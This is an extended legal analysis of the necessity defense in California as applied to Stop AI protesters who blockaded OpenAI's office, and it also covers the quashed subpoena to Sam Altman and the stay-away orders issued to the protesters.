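Trial judges work from a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Under it, a defendant must prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. what she did was not more dangerous than what she avoided;
4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
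5. a reasonable person in her position would have believed so too;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but the defendant must prove necessity. The standard for necessity is lower, a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that something is more likely true than not. The defendant must meet this standard on all six elements.

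Necessity differs from duress, which covers people who commit a crime because someone is threatening them with immediate harm. A person under duress has no time to form a criminal intent. In a necessity case, the harm lies in the immediate future, so the defendant has some time to weigh her options. She commits the crime knowingly, but the law does not punish her. This defense suited the Stop AI defendants because they admitted obstructing OpenAI.

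The danger doesn't have to be dramatic. In 1998 a California appeals court ruled that a homeless man who had broken a local ordinance by sleeping in a park was entitled to have a jury consider necessity. Going without sleep was arguably a significant evil, and he couldn't afford a legal place to sleep.

### Getting past the judge, then the jury

Jurors can consider necessity only if the judge instructs them on it. The judge must do so when the defendant asks and offers "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that would allow a reasonable jury, if it believed all of it, to find that the defense was more likely than not true. The judge isn't supposed to decide at this stage whether witnesses are truthful. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, has a similar threshold. In those trials, the judge reads the evidence in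 the defendant's favor, but it must cover every element of the defense.

Lawyers often argue over whether the jury should be instructed on necessity using an offer of proof, a summary of the evidence the defense would present. If the summary lacks evidence for any element, the judge can refuse the instruction and exclude the evidence as well. That happened to Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist tried in Sonoma County in 2023. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the trial judge barred testimony about necessity and ordered the lawyers to redact every mention of it from the legal opinions Hsiung had relied on.

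For Stop AI, losing at this stage would have defeated much of the purpose of going to trial. In a statement to KQED in December 2025, the group said the trial would be the first time anyone had asked "a jury of normal people" about the threat of extinction from AI. Whether the jury would be asked depended on the judge. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF on the first day of her trial that it would probably last ten days if she could use the necessity defense, and less otherwise.

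Jurors can reject the necessity defense even when a judge lets them consider it. In *People v. Weber*, Milkes (1984) reviewed two San Diego trials of antinuclear protesters. Both juries convicted, though only one had been allowed to consider necessity. Milkes remarked that the defense was perhaps not as pivotal as the defendants claimed. He also ruled that the judge who allowed it had been wrong to instruct the jury on necessity.

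Protesters outside California have persuaded judges to allow the necessity defense and juries to acquit. In *Illinois v. Jarka*, a jury acquitted seven people, including two nuns, whom police had arrested at a demonstration outside a naval base in November 1984. The judge had told jurors that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons violates international law. The case shows that a sympathetic judge can make an acquittal possible, but an Illinois jury verdict has no authority in California.

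### The federal ban on necessity for indirect protest

*United States v. Schoon* (Boochever, 1991) is the broadest ruling against protesters. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In December 1989, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the walls and counters, and obstructed the office's work. Three of them appealed their convictions because the trial judge hadn't let them argue necessity.

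The federal test requires that the defendant chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected her act to avert that harm directly, and had no legal alternative. The trial judge had found that the protesters failed the last three requirements. Boochever could have upheld the convictions on those findings alone, but he held that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience.

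He used the lunch-counter sit-ins of the civil rights movement as an example of direct civil disobedience, because the protesters broke the rule they objected to. He also gave a hypothetical example in which a city ordered a suspected carcinogen put into the drinking water. People who blocked the delivery would be acting directly, because they would be preventing a specific harm. The Tucson protesters, by contrast, did not object to the laws against obstructing a tax office.

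Boochever had three reasons for thinking that indirect protest could never meet the test:

- *The harm.* Protesters of this kind are trying to change a law or policy. A policy that Congress has validly adopted can't count as a harm in court, however much someone hates it.
- *The effect.* A prisoner who leaves a burning cell saves himself by leaving. Obstructing a tax office saves nobody in El Salvador unless Congress then changes its mind.
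- *The alternatives.* Congress can always change the policy, so lobbying Congress is always a lawful alternative, even if it has little chance of success.

He chose not to rely on imminence, because he accepted that people might protest indirectly against a harm that was imminent. His rule would therefore bar the defense even if AI were about to kill everyone.

Boochever also had practical reasons for a flat ban. Judges were wasting time on claims that always failed, and protesters were breaking the law in the false hope of an acquittal. He thought the defendants really wanted publicity for their cause. Legal scholars had accused judges of raising the normally low threshold for the defense to keep these cases from juries, and he thought an open ban would at least be honest. Judge Fernandez agreed that the three should lose, but thought the court's earlier decisions prevented it from banning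 the defense in all such cases.

The ruling has limited force against Stop AI. Federal courts don't decide what counts as a defense to a California crime, so a San Francisco judge could find Boochever's reasoning persuasive but didn't have to follow it. His reasoning also centers on policies enacted by Congress, and Congress never voted for OpenAI to build AGI. Boochever thought a valid law could not be a harm, but a private company's project can be. Stop AI could also compare itself to the people blocking the carcinogen, since its members said they were physically preventing OpenAI from building something lethal.

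That comparison works only if the blockade stops the dangerous work. Boochever's point about alternatives also applies to protests against a private company, because Stop AI wants a government ban and people can campaign for one legally.

### Nuclear weapons, abortion clinics and poultry farms

California's own cases are a bigger obstacle. The closest parallel is *In re Weller* (White, 1985). The defendants believed the Trident missile was making nuclear war imminent, so they trespassed at Lockheed, the private company developing it, to hand leaflets to employees. They wanted Robert Aldridge, a former Lockheed engineer who had led a Trident design group, to testify about the danger. The trial judge wouldn't allow the necessity defense, and the appeals court agreed.

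White didn't dispute the danger, but he thought the "most obvious deficiency" was that the protesters had lawful alternatives. They replied that they had tried leaflets and political campaigns without success, and they relied on the 1974 prison case. In that case, an inmate had escaped to avoid an imminent sexual attack, and the court accepted that a history of futile complaints could show there was no real alternative. White answered that a prison is not a democracy, and that in a free society "neither the political process nor the avenue of lawful protest is ...".

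More evidence of danger can't fix this problem for Stop AI. Aldridge was the kind of insider the group hoped to put on the stand, and his testimony would have made no difference. Stop AI's best answer is that White was discussing national defense policy, which elected officials set, whereas a company decides for itself whether to build AGI. But citizens can ask legislators to restrain a company, just as they can ask for a missile to be cancelled.

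Milkes put more weight on timing. His defendants had blocked streets and trespassed at a defense contractor and a Navy submarine base. He wrote that necessity "is not a cause or a potentiality" and requires an immediate fear. Otherwise, he argued, hungry people could loot markets and people in pain could rob hospitals for drugs. He recognized that some people see the threat of nuclear war as a matter of survival, but said hunger and homelessness are too for those who suffer them.

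The abortion cases depend on what counts as an evil. In July 1989 about 50 protesters blockaded a family planning clinic in Ventura, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds Guilt of Clinic Protesters*. Police arrested 17, and three of them pleaded necessity when charged with obstructing a public passage and refusing to disperse. Abbe (1991), in *People v. Garziano*, rejected the plea because the protesters were interfering with patients' constitutional rights, and a court could not treat a constitutionally protected abortion as a "significant evil". He also thought the six-part test was too generous, although it is essentially the one judges use today.

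OpenAI can't claim the same protection, since nobody has a comparable constitutional right to build AGI. A prosecutor could rely on a related principle, that necessity can't override a choice the legislature has made. One California court refused the defense to a woman who had hoarded dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law expressly allowed shelters to do that. The argument is weaker against Stop AI, because lawmakers had not banned AGI but had not expressly authorized it either.

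The most recent and most damaging decision came in Hsiung's case. He and several hundred other activists entered an egg farm in 2018 to film conditions and remove birds they believed were suffering. A year later he advised activists who did something similar at a duck farm. He had reported his concerns to the authorities many times and consulted a veterinarian and lawyers. The trial judge ruled out the necessity defense partly because the victims were animals and partly because the action was planned.

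The California Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on April 30, 2026. It was willing to assume that cruelty to animals could count as an evil, but it found no emergency, which it defined as something unforeseen that requires immediate action. The activists had taken legal advice, trained volunteers and timed both actions to coincide with a conference. The judges also noted that Hsiung could have sworn a complaint before a magistrate, who would have had to issue a search warrant if the complaint met the statute's terms.

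A planned act can still be a response to an emergency. A lifeboat crew trains for months, but the people it rescues are still in immediate danger. In *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), Christopher Berry, a lawyer for an animal rights group that supported Hsiung, makes a similar argument that cruelty "does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing", provided that every lawful remedy has failed. The argument is fair because preparation shows how much time the rescuer had, but is little evidence of how much time the victim had.

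But a trial judge in San Francisco couldn't simply adopt Berry's view, because the court that decided Hsiung's appeal also covers San Francisco and had published its opinion as precedent a month before Kaufmyn's trial. The court declined to follow a 2021 decision by Washington State's highest court to the extent that it conflicted with California law. That decision, in the case of a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil, was much more favorable to protesters.

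### The Boston pipeline case

Supporters of Stop AI have cited a 2018 case in Boston as an acquittal on grounds of necessity. Thirteen people had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline in the West Roxbury neighborhood because they believed it would worsen climate change. They prepared to argue necessity before a jury, but shortly before the trial, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, roughly comparable to traffic tickets.

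Judge Mary Ann Driscoll heard the case without a jury. She let the defendants explain why they had acted, then found them "not responsible" by reason of necessity. This was a civil finding, so calling it an acquittal is misleading. By then, none of the defendants faced jail or a criminal conviction.

The Boston case showed that a judge could accept a necessity defense for a protest against a slow, global danger, but it was a trial judge's ruling in another state, and no other court had to follow it. It also showed how prosecutors can avoid a jury trial on necessity by reducing the charges until the defendants no longer have a right to a jury. San Francisco's prosecutors instead kept the charges against Kaufmyn as misdemeanors, which gave her the jury that the Boston protesters had wanted but also exposed her to jail.

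### Applying the test to February 22, 2025

On the facts of the Saturday blockade, some of the six elements are easy for the defense and others are very hard.

The defense's best argument on **emergency** is that an emergency begins when the chance to prevent a disaster is running out, which may be long before anyone dies. A prisoner doesn't have to wait until the fire reaches his cell to escape. David Krueger, the AI safety researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said at her press conference that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. A gun to the head is an immediate danger even if you don't know when, or whether, it will be fired. Reichstadter told KQED that companies were pushing humanity toward a cliff and that nobody knew how close the edge was.

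A prosecutor would answer that the protesters didn't behave as if they were in an emergency. They advertised the event in advance and chose a day when the office was closed. Their previous known blockade had been four months earlier. After the Hsiung decision, that much planning alone would probably defeat the defense.

Kaufmyn's statement that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years" doesn't help establish necessity. In the cases where California courts have allowed the defense, the danger was immediate. The inmate feared an imminent attack, and the homeless man needed somewhere to sleep that night. In a 1983 case, a drunk driver followed a police car carrying his girlfriend because he feared what the officer might do to her.

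Courts ask about timing to determine whether defendants had time to act lawfully instead. Kaufmyn's estimate of one to three years, given in November 2025, left a lot of time. Even the low end allowed for the midterm elections of November 2026, and the high end also allowed for a presidential election.

She said this nine months after the blockade, but the legal test concerns what she believed when she acted. In February 2025, Stop AI was telling supporters that, according to Altman, AGI would arrive that year. That helps the defense more, but AGI arriving in 2025 wouldn't have meant extinction in 2025. The group would have had to show that the arrival itself was a point of no return, and that it was so close that there was no time to try anything else. Everyone was still alive when Kaufmyn went on trial, but that alone would not defeat the defense, since a reasonable belief can turn out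 to be wrong.

Citing the present-day harms that Remmelt had wanted in the plea would have avoided the timing problem. But those harms are much smaller evils than extinction, and people can respond to many of them with lawsuits or new laws.

To argue that the defendants had no **lawful alternatives**, the defense could point to the legal protest in January 2025, which had no visible effect on OpenAI. It could also distinguish Hsiung's case, because he could have taken a sworn complaint to a magistrate, while no comparable procedure existed for someone who believed that a company was about to end the world. No agency had the power to order OpenAI to stop building AGI, and persuading Congress to create one might take too long to prevent the disaster the defendants feared.

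White's decision answers this argument well, because he held that failing to persuade people doesn't exhaust the lawful alternatives. Stop AI had existed for about a year or less, which is hardly long enough to show that politics can't work. The poll it often cited was also evidence against this claim, because a cause with majority support has a better chance than most in a democracy. The police had also offered the protesters a lawful alternative a few feet away.

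The third element, **whether the act created a greater danger**, favors the defense. Nobody was violent, and the inconvenience of a chained door is trivial compared with human extinction. A prosecutor could say that chaining an exit would endanger a guard inside if there were a fire, but that risk is small. The prosecutor's better argument is that excusing such acts would encourage others. A California court said in a 2002 case that breaking the law to preempt "some future, necessarily speculative threat to life" is itself the greater evil, according to a later ruling quoted by the legal research service Alexi.

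There is little reason to doubt that the protesters sincerely believed in the danger, and Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail over it. However, the instruction requires a belief that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. KQED reported that the defendants wanted a trial partly to raise awareness, and Reichstadter boasted that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". A prosecutor could argue that they considered the blockade good publicity rather than necessary. The defense could reply that they believed publicity was the only way to get a ban in time.

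Whether the belief was **reasonable** also depends on separating the danger from the act. The defense had good evidence that the danger was worth taking seriously, including Hinton's 20% estimate and Altman's own statement that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". A prosecutor would find it awkward to call that fear absurd when the head of the company had expressed it.

But a reasonable person could share the fear without thinking it necessary to chain a door. Many people who worry about extinction instead campaign for laws or work on making AI safer. The 20% figure isn't evidence that the danger was immediate, let alone that locking an empty building would reduce it.

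Unlike the federal test, California's instruction doesn't separately list whether the blockade **could have averted the harm**. But this still matters to whether the defendant acted "to prevent" the harm and whether anyone could reasonably think the act necessary. The defense could argue that she doesn't have to prove the blockade worked, that repeated blockades might slow the company down, and that any delay would give governments more time to act.

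The prosecution has the stronger argument here. The office was closed, so there was little or no work to interrupt, and chaining a door in San Francisco doesn't shut down computers in data centers elsewhere. Even if the blockade had stopped OpenAI, the company's competitors would have continued. Judge Richard Paez used similar reasoning when he refused the necessity defense to anti-abortion protesters who had blockaded a clinic in Los Angeles, because "there is no way it can be shown that abortions were stopped that day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rules Against Main Defense Claim of Anti-Abortionists* (1989). That blockade was much more directly connected to the harm it was meant to prevent than Stop AI's was.

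The last element, **that the defendant did not contribute to the emergency**, is easy for Kaufmyn to meet. She taught computer science for decades, but a jury would be very unlikely to hold her responsible for OpenAI's research.

The defense is therefore strong on the third and sixth elements and reasonably strong on sincere belief. It probably fails to show an emergency or a lack of lawful alternatives, and it struggles to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. A judge can refuse the instruction if the evidence falls short on a single element, so a judge who followed the decisions in Weller's and Hsiung's cases would have had good grounds to keep necessity from the jury.

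### Why expected value isn't enough

Many people who worry about AI reason in terms of expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so if a blockade reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, its expected benefit would be eight lives, without counting future generations. A few hours of obstruction at a closed office seems minor by comparison.

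The six elements of the necessity defense can't make up for one another. This differs from an expected-value calculation, in which a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. The scale of extinction helps to show a significant evil, and it helps when the court compares the danger avoided with the danger created. But it doesn't make a distant harm immediate or remove lawful alternatives.

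The defendant must prove each element "more likely than not", but the disaster itself need not be more than 50% likely. Someone who tears down a shed to stop a fire spreading may have a good defense even if the fire might have died out. Jurors could find it more likely than not that AI posed a serious risk, say 20%, and treat that risk as a significant evil.

They would still have to decide whether the blockade was necessary to prevent extinction. In this example, the blockade would reduce the risk from 20% to 19.9999999%, so it would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survived. Such an act might be worth doing, but it's hard to call it necessary.

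If members could have protested on the sidewalk, the expected-value argument should also count only what the blockade achieved beyond a legal protest. That difference might be smaller than one in a billion, and it could be negative if the blockade put people off the cause. Courts applying the necessity defense also compare the crime with legal alternatives, but they don't excuse it just because it would work slightly better.

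Boochever described necessity as "essentially, a utilitarian defense", meaning that it excuses a crime that does society more good than harm. He thought strict requirements were needed to stop people from committing crimes that did no good. Without them, an expected-value calculation could make almost any crime look justified if the imagined catastrophe were big enough. Someone who believed that AGI would soon cure every disease could use the same arithmetic to justify breaking the law to obstruct Stop AI. Judges would have to decide which forecasts to believe, and people would learn whether a court accepted theirs only after committing the crime.

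### A mistaken belief in necessity

The Hsiung decision made necessity harder to argue, but it also gave protesters another defense. The California Court of Appeal reversed Hsiung's conviction for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, holding that the jury should have heard evidence that he honestly, though wrongly, believed necessity made his conduct lawful. One of the four charges against Kaufmyn was for the same offense.

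A mistake about the law is usually no excuse. But some crimes require a *specific intent*, meaning a particular purpose beyond doing the act itself, and an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked it. The court classified trespass with intent to interfere as one of these crimes. Hsiung knew that trespassing was generally a crime, but the judges said he could still have honestly believed that the law permitted it in his situation.

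This defense doesn't require a real emergency, so it avoids the biggest weakness in Stop AI's case. Reichstadter publicly claimed a "right of necessity" moments before he chained the doors, which is evidence that he believed he had one. Kaufmyn would have had to show that she believed this too. Hsiung had much better evidence, because he went to the farm carrying a law professor's written opinion that he could successfully plead necessity. A prosecutor could point out that Kirchner called the blockade "civil disobedience", which suggests that the group knew it was breaking the law.

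Even a successful defense based on mistaken belief would not have cleared Kaufmyn of every charge. The court upheld Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave private property when asked, a charge his mistake-of-law argument had never covered. Kaufmyn's charge of refusing to disperse was similar, since prosecutors had to prove only that she willfully stayed after a lawful order.

California's attorney general objected strongly to this part of the ruling. Roemer reported in July 2026 that Seth Schalit, a lawyer in the attorney general's office, had complained that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that defendants could use their own moral code to escape conviction. By then both sides had asked the Supreme Court of California to review the case. Hsiung's supporters wanted it to relax the emergency requirement, while the attorney general wanted it to eliminate the new defense.

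## The subpoena to Sam Altman and the stay-away orders

Before a jury can consider necessity, the defense must satisfy the judge that there is evidence for it. In the autumn of 2025, the three Stop AI defendants hoped to get some of that evidence from Sam Altman. An investigator served him with a subpoena in front of a theater audience that November, but the court quashed it a month later, and there is no sign that he testified. In the meantime, Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters, allegedly in violation of a court order, and was jailed the night before his trial was due to start.

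### On stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater

On November 3, 2025, Altman appeared with Golden State Warriors coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. They had just sat down with their host, Manny Yekutiel, when a man from the second row jumped onto the stage and held out a piece of paper. He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena for Altman, according to Simon and Council's (2025) SFGATE article, *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*. Yekutiel got up to block him, then passed the paper over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked off with it. Altman stayed seated, and the audience booed as guards led the man away.

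Yekutiel said afterwards that he suspected a stunt. But the next day the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, confirmed that the man was one of its investigators. A spokesperson, Valerie Ibarra, told Simon and Council that the office had already tried several times to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Those attempts make the choice of venue easier to defend, since a public talk was one of the few places where an investigator could be sure of finding him. Altman never touched the subpoena, but California's courts treat people as served even if they refuse to take the document.

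Stop AI claimed credit overnight, writing on X that "our public defender" had subpoenaed Altman. The group said the trial would be about blocking OpenAI's front door "on multiple occasions" and blocking the road outside. The only known road blockade was in September 2024, so the group evidently expected one trial to cover both the 2024 protests and the chained doors.

It is unclear which defendant the investigator was working for. A public defender's office usually represents only one of several people charged together, because their interests may conflict. By June 2026 Kaufmyn's lawyer was Rose Mishaan, and Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her own attorney had subpoenaed Altman. She may have been speaking imprecisely or may have changed lawyers, or there may have been a second subpoena.

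### What the defense wanted from Altman

Reichstadter told KQED that Altman was to testify "to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman was unlikely to say that, so a more realistic aim was to have him confirm under oath what he had already said in public.

In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he made the "lights out for all of us" remark that Kaufmyn quoted on the steps of City Hall, and signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. On the night of the subpoena, people laughed when he told the audience that AI was unusual in that "it could go really wrong", according to Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*.

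Altman's earlier statements fit two parts of the necessity defense well, because they suggest that the feared harm is serious and that a reasonable person could fear it. They also predate the February 2025 blockade, so they could have shaped the defendants' beliefs at the time. His remark at the theater came too late for that, although it showed that he hadn't changed his mind.

But the defense didn't need Altman in the courtroom to prove that he had said these things. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A recording of Altman warning about extinction would be hearsay if the defense used it to prove that AI could cause extinction, but not if Kaufmyn used it to explain why she was afraid, because then it would matter only that she heard it. A judge could therefore let jurors hear the "lights out" remark without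 requiring Altman to attend.

Altman's live testimony could have added facts that only an insider would know, such as how soon OpenAI expected to build AGI and whether it had any way to control it. If he had testified that AGI was months away and that nobody knew how to control it, he would have helped the defense show an emergency, which was its hardest problem. The defendants had no apparent reason to expect that answer. He had used "lights out" to describe the worst case, and had described the best case as extraordinarily good. He would probably have told jurors that the danger was real but that OpenAI was managing it.

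A prosecutor could also have asked Altman whether chaining the doors on a Saturday had slowed the company down. If he had said no, the defendants would have faced testimony from him that their blockade was useless, which would have been relevant to whether anyone could reasonably have thought it necessary.

### What a party must show to compel a witness

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to compel witnesses to testify for them. In California a defense lawyer or a public defender's investigator can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so no judge had to decide that Altman knew anything relevant before the investigator climbed onto the stage.

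That question arises when the witness asks the court to quash the subpoena. In *United States v. Valenzuela-Bernal* (1982), a case about witnesses whom the government had deported, the US Supreme Court said that a defendant must at least plausibly show that the missing testimony would have been material (roughly, able to affect the outcome), favorable, and more than a repetition of what available witnesses could say. California judges can also exclude relevant evidence if it would waste too much time or confuse the jury. Being famous or busy doesn't excuse a witness, but a judge may ask whether someone else could give the same evidence.

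Altman's testimony had little bearing on the charges themselves. Police officers and OpenAI's staff could describe the chain and the refusal to move, and the defendants weren't disputing those facts. His testimony mattered only if the judge allowed the necessity defense. Kaufmyn recognized this when she told Gazetteer SF on June 1, 2026, "If we get the necessity defense, it is more than appropriate" to call him.

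The defense wanted Altman's testimony to help establish necessity, but it needed a favorable ruling on necessity before his testimony became relevant. An offer of proof can solve this problem when the witness is friendly, but Altman had hired lawyers to keep him from testifying. The defense could only point to his past statements and argue that he would have to repeat them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, could also explain the danger, and he testified for Kaufmyn at her trial. Altman's general views would have added little to Russell's, except that they came from the head of OpenAI. Jurors might dismiss a critic's warning as one side of a scientific dispute, but they would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from him.

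### From Judge Evangelista to the December ruling

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21, 2025, Judge Maria E. Evangelista ruled that the trial judge should decide, KQED reported. This made sense because the trial judge would also rule on the necessity defense, and Altman's relevance depended on that ruling. The subpoena remained in force until the trial judge decided whether to throw it out.

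The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF. It is unclear which judge did so or why. KQED still described the question as undecided on December 5, so the ruling probably came later that month. The judge may have found that Altman had nothing relevant to say, or may have had a narrower reason, such as the trial's postponement to the end of January or the lack of any decision on necessity.

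On the day her trial began, Kaufmyn said that she and her legal team "do hope to reissue the subpoena". The District Attorney announced her conviction eight days later. Reports of the trial mention testimony from Russell but none from Altman, so either the defense never reissued the subpoena or a second attempt also failed.

### The joint trial that never took place

Kirchner, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter were supposed to stand trial together on November 21, 2025, at the courthouse at 850 Bryant Street. In its notice for a press conference that day, Stop AI called the trial a "first-of-a-kind trial in history". Kirchner said in the notice that the three were acting on a "legal and moral obligation", and Reichstadter invited people everywhere to take direct action against similar projects.

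Kirchner missed the hearing, and the court postponed the trial for two weeks, to December 5. Levy's report for the public radio station KALW described the postponement under the headline "Trial for Stop-AI activists begins". The court then moved the date again, to January 29, 2026. It is unclear what happened on that day.

The trial that took place in June had only one defendant, Kaufmyn. She said the court had told her the previous Thursday to appear on Monday, June 1. Kirchner was still missing, but Reichstadter was speaking to the crowd outside City Hall an hour before she was due in court. The court may have separated his case from hers, or his charges may have ended some other way.

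Being tried alone probably had some advantages for Kaufmyn. Her jury had to consider only the events of February 22, 2025. A jury in a joint trial might also have heard about the three blockades of 2024, which prosecutors could have used to portray the group as habitual lawbreakers. She also avoided being tried with an absent co-defendant whom police considered a possible threat to OpenAI's staff. But a joint trial would have attracted more attention, which all three had said they wanted.

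### The courtroom as a platform

The defendants were open about that aim. Altman could ignore protesters outside his office but not a subpoena, which the defendants could issue only because prosecutors had charged them. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades were "the reason why Sam Altman was served".

The subpoena brought Stop AI a few days of publicity, which reached remarkably far for a group with perhaps 20 active members. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* and The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* covered it for national audiences, as did Frank Landymore at the technology site Futurism. The Express Tribune reported it in Pakistan.

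News coverage focused mostly on the confrontation with Altman on stage. The Daily Beast opened its story with the boos, and the local television station KTVU treated the episode as a brief interruption in its article *Warriors coach Steve Kerr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss leadership, innovation*. Quartz reported that Altman would have to appear as a witness, which turned out to be wrong. Within three weeks, coverage of Stop AI had shifted to the alarm over Kirchner.

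The attention didn't last until the trial. Only one news outlet came to Kaufmyn's press conference on June 1, 2026. She put this down partly to the short notice from the court, and said that many people were probably watching the livestream. Both explanations are plausible, but the subpoena had made news abroad seven months earlier without any notice. A misdemeanor trial with several days of testimony about a door had less to attract reporters than the subpoena, which involved a celebrity and was caught on video in front of an audience.

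The subpoena produced no evidence. Russell willingly gave the defense its expert testimony, and Altman's public statements were freely available online. The group could have had both without sending anyone onto a stage. By failing to get Altman, it perhaps lost at most the chance to see him answer questions.

Stop AI also took a risk by saying openly that the trial was for publicity, because a judge can quash a subpoena that seems designed to embarrass or harass rather than to obtain evidence. Altman's lawyers could point to Stop AI's posts, including the one that accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". There is no evidence that such posts influenced the December ruling, but they can't have helped Stop AI's case.

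### The legal basis for stay-away orders

While the lawyers argued about Altman's attendance in court, Reichstadter was under another judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. California judges can issue stay-away orders at two stages of a case, with a different legal basis at each.

Before trial, the defendant is presumed innocent, so a stay-away order can't be a punishment. Judges usually impose it as a condition of release. Defendants released without paying bail have to promise to obey reasonable conditions, which commonly include staying away from the scene of the alleged crime. California law also allows a separate protective order where there is good cause to believe that someone has harmed or intimidated a victim or witness, or is likely to. Reichstadter's order was probably a release condition, because the judge imposed it after an earlier arrest and the blockades had been nonviolent.

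*After conviction*, a judge can make staying away a condition of probation, which lets an offender remain free, or serve only a short time in jail, in return for following rules. Probation for most misdemeanors lasts a year at most. The conditions generally have to relate to the crime or to preventing future crimes. The Supreme Court of California read this requirement broadly in *People v. Moran* (2016). Moran had stolen from one Home Depot store, and the court let a judge ban him from every Home Depot in the state, including the parking lots.

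A protester's case is harder than one involving Home Depot, where people don't go to exercise free speech. The order may ban her from the best place to deliver her message, including a public sidewalk where everyone else may stand. California courts require any condition that limits constitutional rights to be closely tailored to its purpose. If the purpose is to stop her from blocking a door, a judge could order her only not to block it, but she has already blocked it despite a law against doing so.

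The US Supreme Court weighed similar arguments in *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), about a court order against anti-abortion protesters in Florida. The justices asked whether the order restricted more speech than necessary to serve an important public interest. They upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around a clinic's entrances and driveway, even though it covered public sidewalk, partly because a narrower order had failed to keep the entrances clear. They struck down a ban on approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic without their consent.

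### Reichstadter's arrest

On Wednesday, December 3, 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would go on protesting at OpenAI. He wrote that the days left to end "the race to superintelligence" were "dwindling rapidly". Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day and booked him into the county jail that evening for allegedly violating the order. He was due in court for trial the following morning. KQED reported that jail records on Friday showed he was still there, held without bond.

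Holding someone without bond on misdemeanor charges is unusual, but he had been in custody for less than a day and may not have seen a judge yet. His release date is unclear, but he was free by June 1, 2026, when he spoke outside City Hall.

Disobeying a court order is a crime, and judges can also revoke a defendant's release for it. Prosecutors could easily have shown that Reichstadter went back on purpose, because he had announced it. Proving that he entered the area the order covered might have been harder, because KQED described the order as barring him from OpenAI's "premises" and reported that he was protesting "outside" the headquarters. He might not have violated the order if it covered only OpenAI's property and he had stayed on the sidewalk, but that defense would fail if the order also required him to keep a certain distance from the building.

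He could also have challenged the order on free-speech grounds. Under federal law, people who disobey a court's injunction usually can't defend themselves by arguing that it was unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court applied that rule in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) to Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who had marched in defiance of an injunction. In California, however, a person accused of violating an injunction can argue at trial that it was invalid, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *People v. Gonzalez* (1996). The same reasoning would probably apply to a release condition, although a judge might point out that Reichstadter had accepted the condition in return for his freedom.

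Reichstadter seems not to have been tried on the 2024 charges, the February 2025 charges or the alleged breach of the order. On June 22, 2026, Gazetteer SF still described Kaufmyn as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Reichstadter's charges may still be pending, or prosecutors may have dropped them or agreed to a plea.

Krueger, a supporter of Kaufmyn, later called her "the first person to go to jail over this", according to NDTV. She may well be the first person a court *sentenced* to jail for a protest against AI, but Reichstadter had been held in custody over one eight months earlier.

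In April 2026, Stop AI wrote on X that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner from the group in 2025, Fortune reported. A few days earlier, a man had allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house, which gave the group a strong reason to distance itself from its more confrontational founders.

### Kaufmyn's 20 yards

Kaufmyn received her own stay-away order when she was sentenced in June 2026. She must stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, Gazetteer SF reported. The order is probably a condition of probation.

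Twenty yards is 60 feet, more than the 36 feet that the US Supreme Court accepted in Florida but far less than 300 feet. A protester with a bullhorn can easily be heard from that distance. But the order almost certainly bars Kaufmyn, though no one else, from the sidewalk a few feet from OpenAI's doors, where police had invited her to continue protesting in February 2025. In her office's announcement after the verdict, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins praised officers for trying "to fairly accommodate the protest".

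This gives her a reasonable argument that the order is too broad. A ban on entering OpenAI's property or touching its doors would have prevented another blockade while still allowing her on the sidewalk. Prosecutors could answer that she had already refused to stay on the sidewalk when officers offered it, and that she said after her conviction that she was undeterred. A small buffer zone is also much easier to enforce than a rule about what she does at the door. The order would probably survive because it covers a short distance, applies to one building and binds only someone a jury has convicted of obstructing that building.

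Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date. The judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed the business-interference count, according to Mishaan on First Amendment grounds. It is unclear whether the challenge succeeded. The order may have made little difference to Kaufmyn's plans. She said she and her fellow organizers had already begun moving their protests from AI companies to City Hall, where the legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

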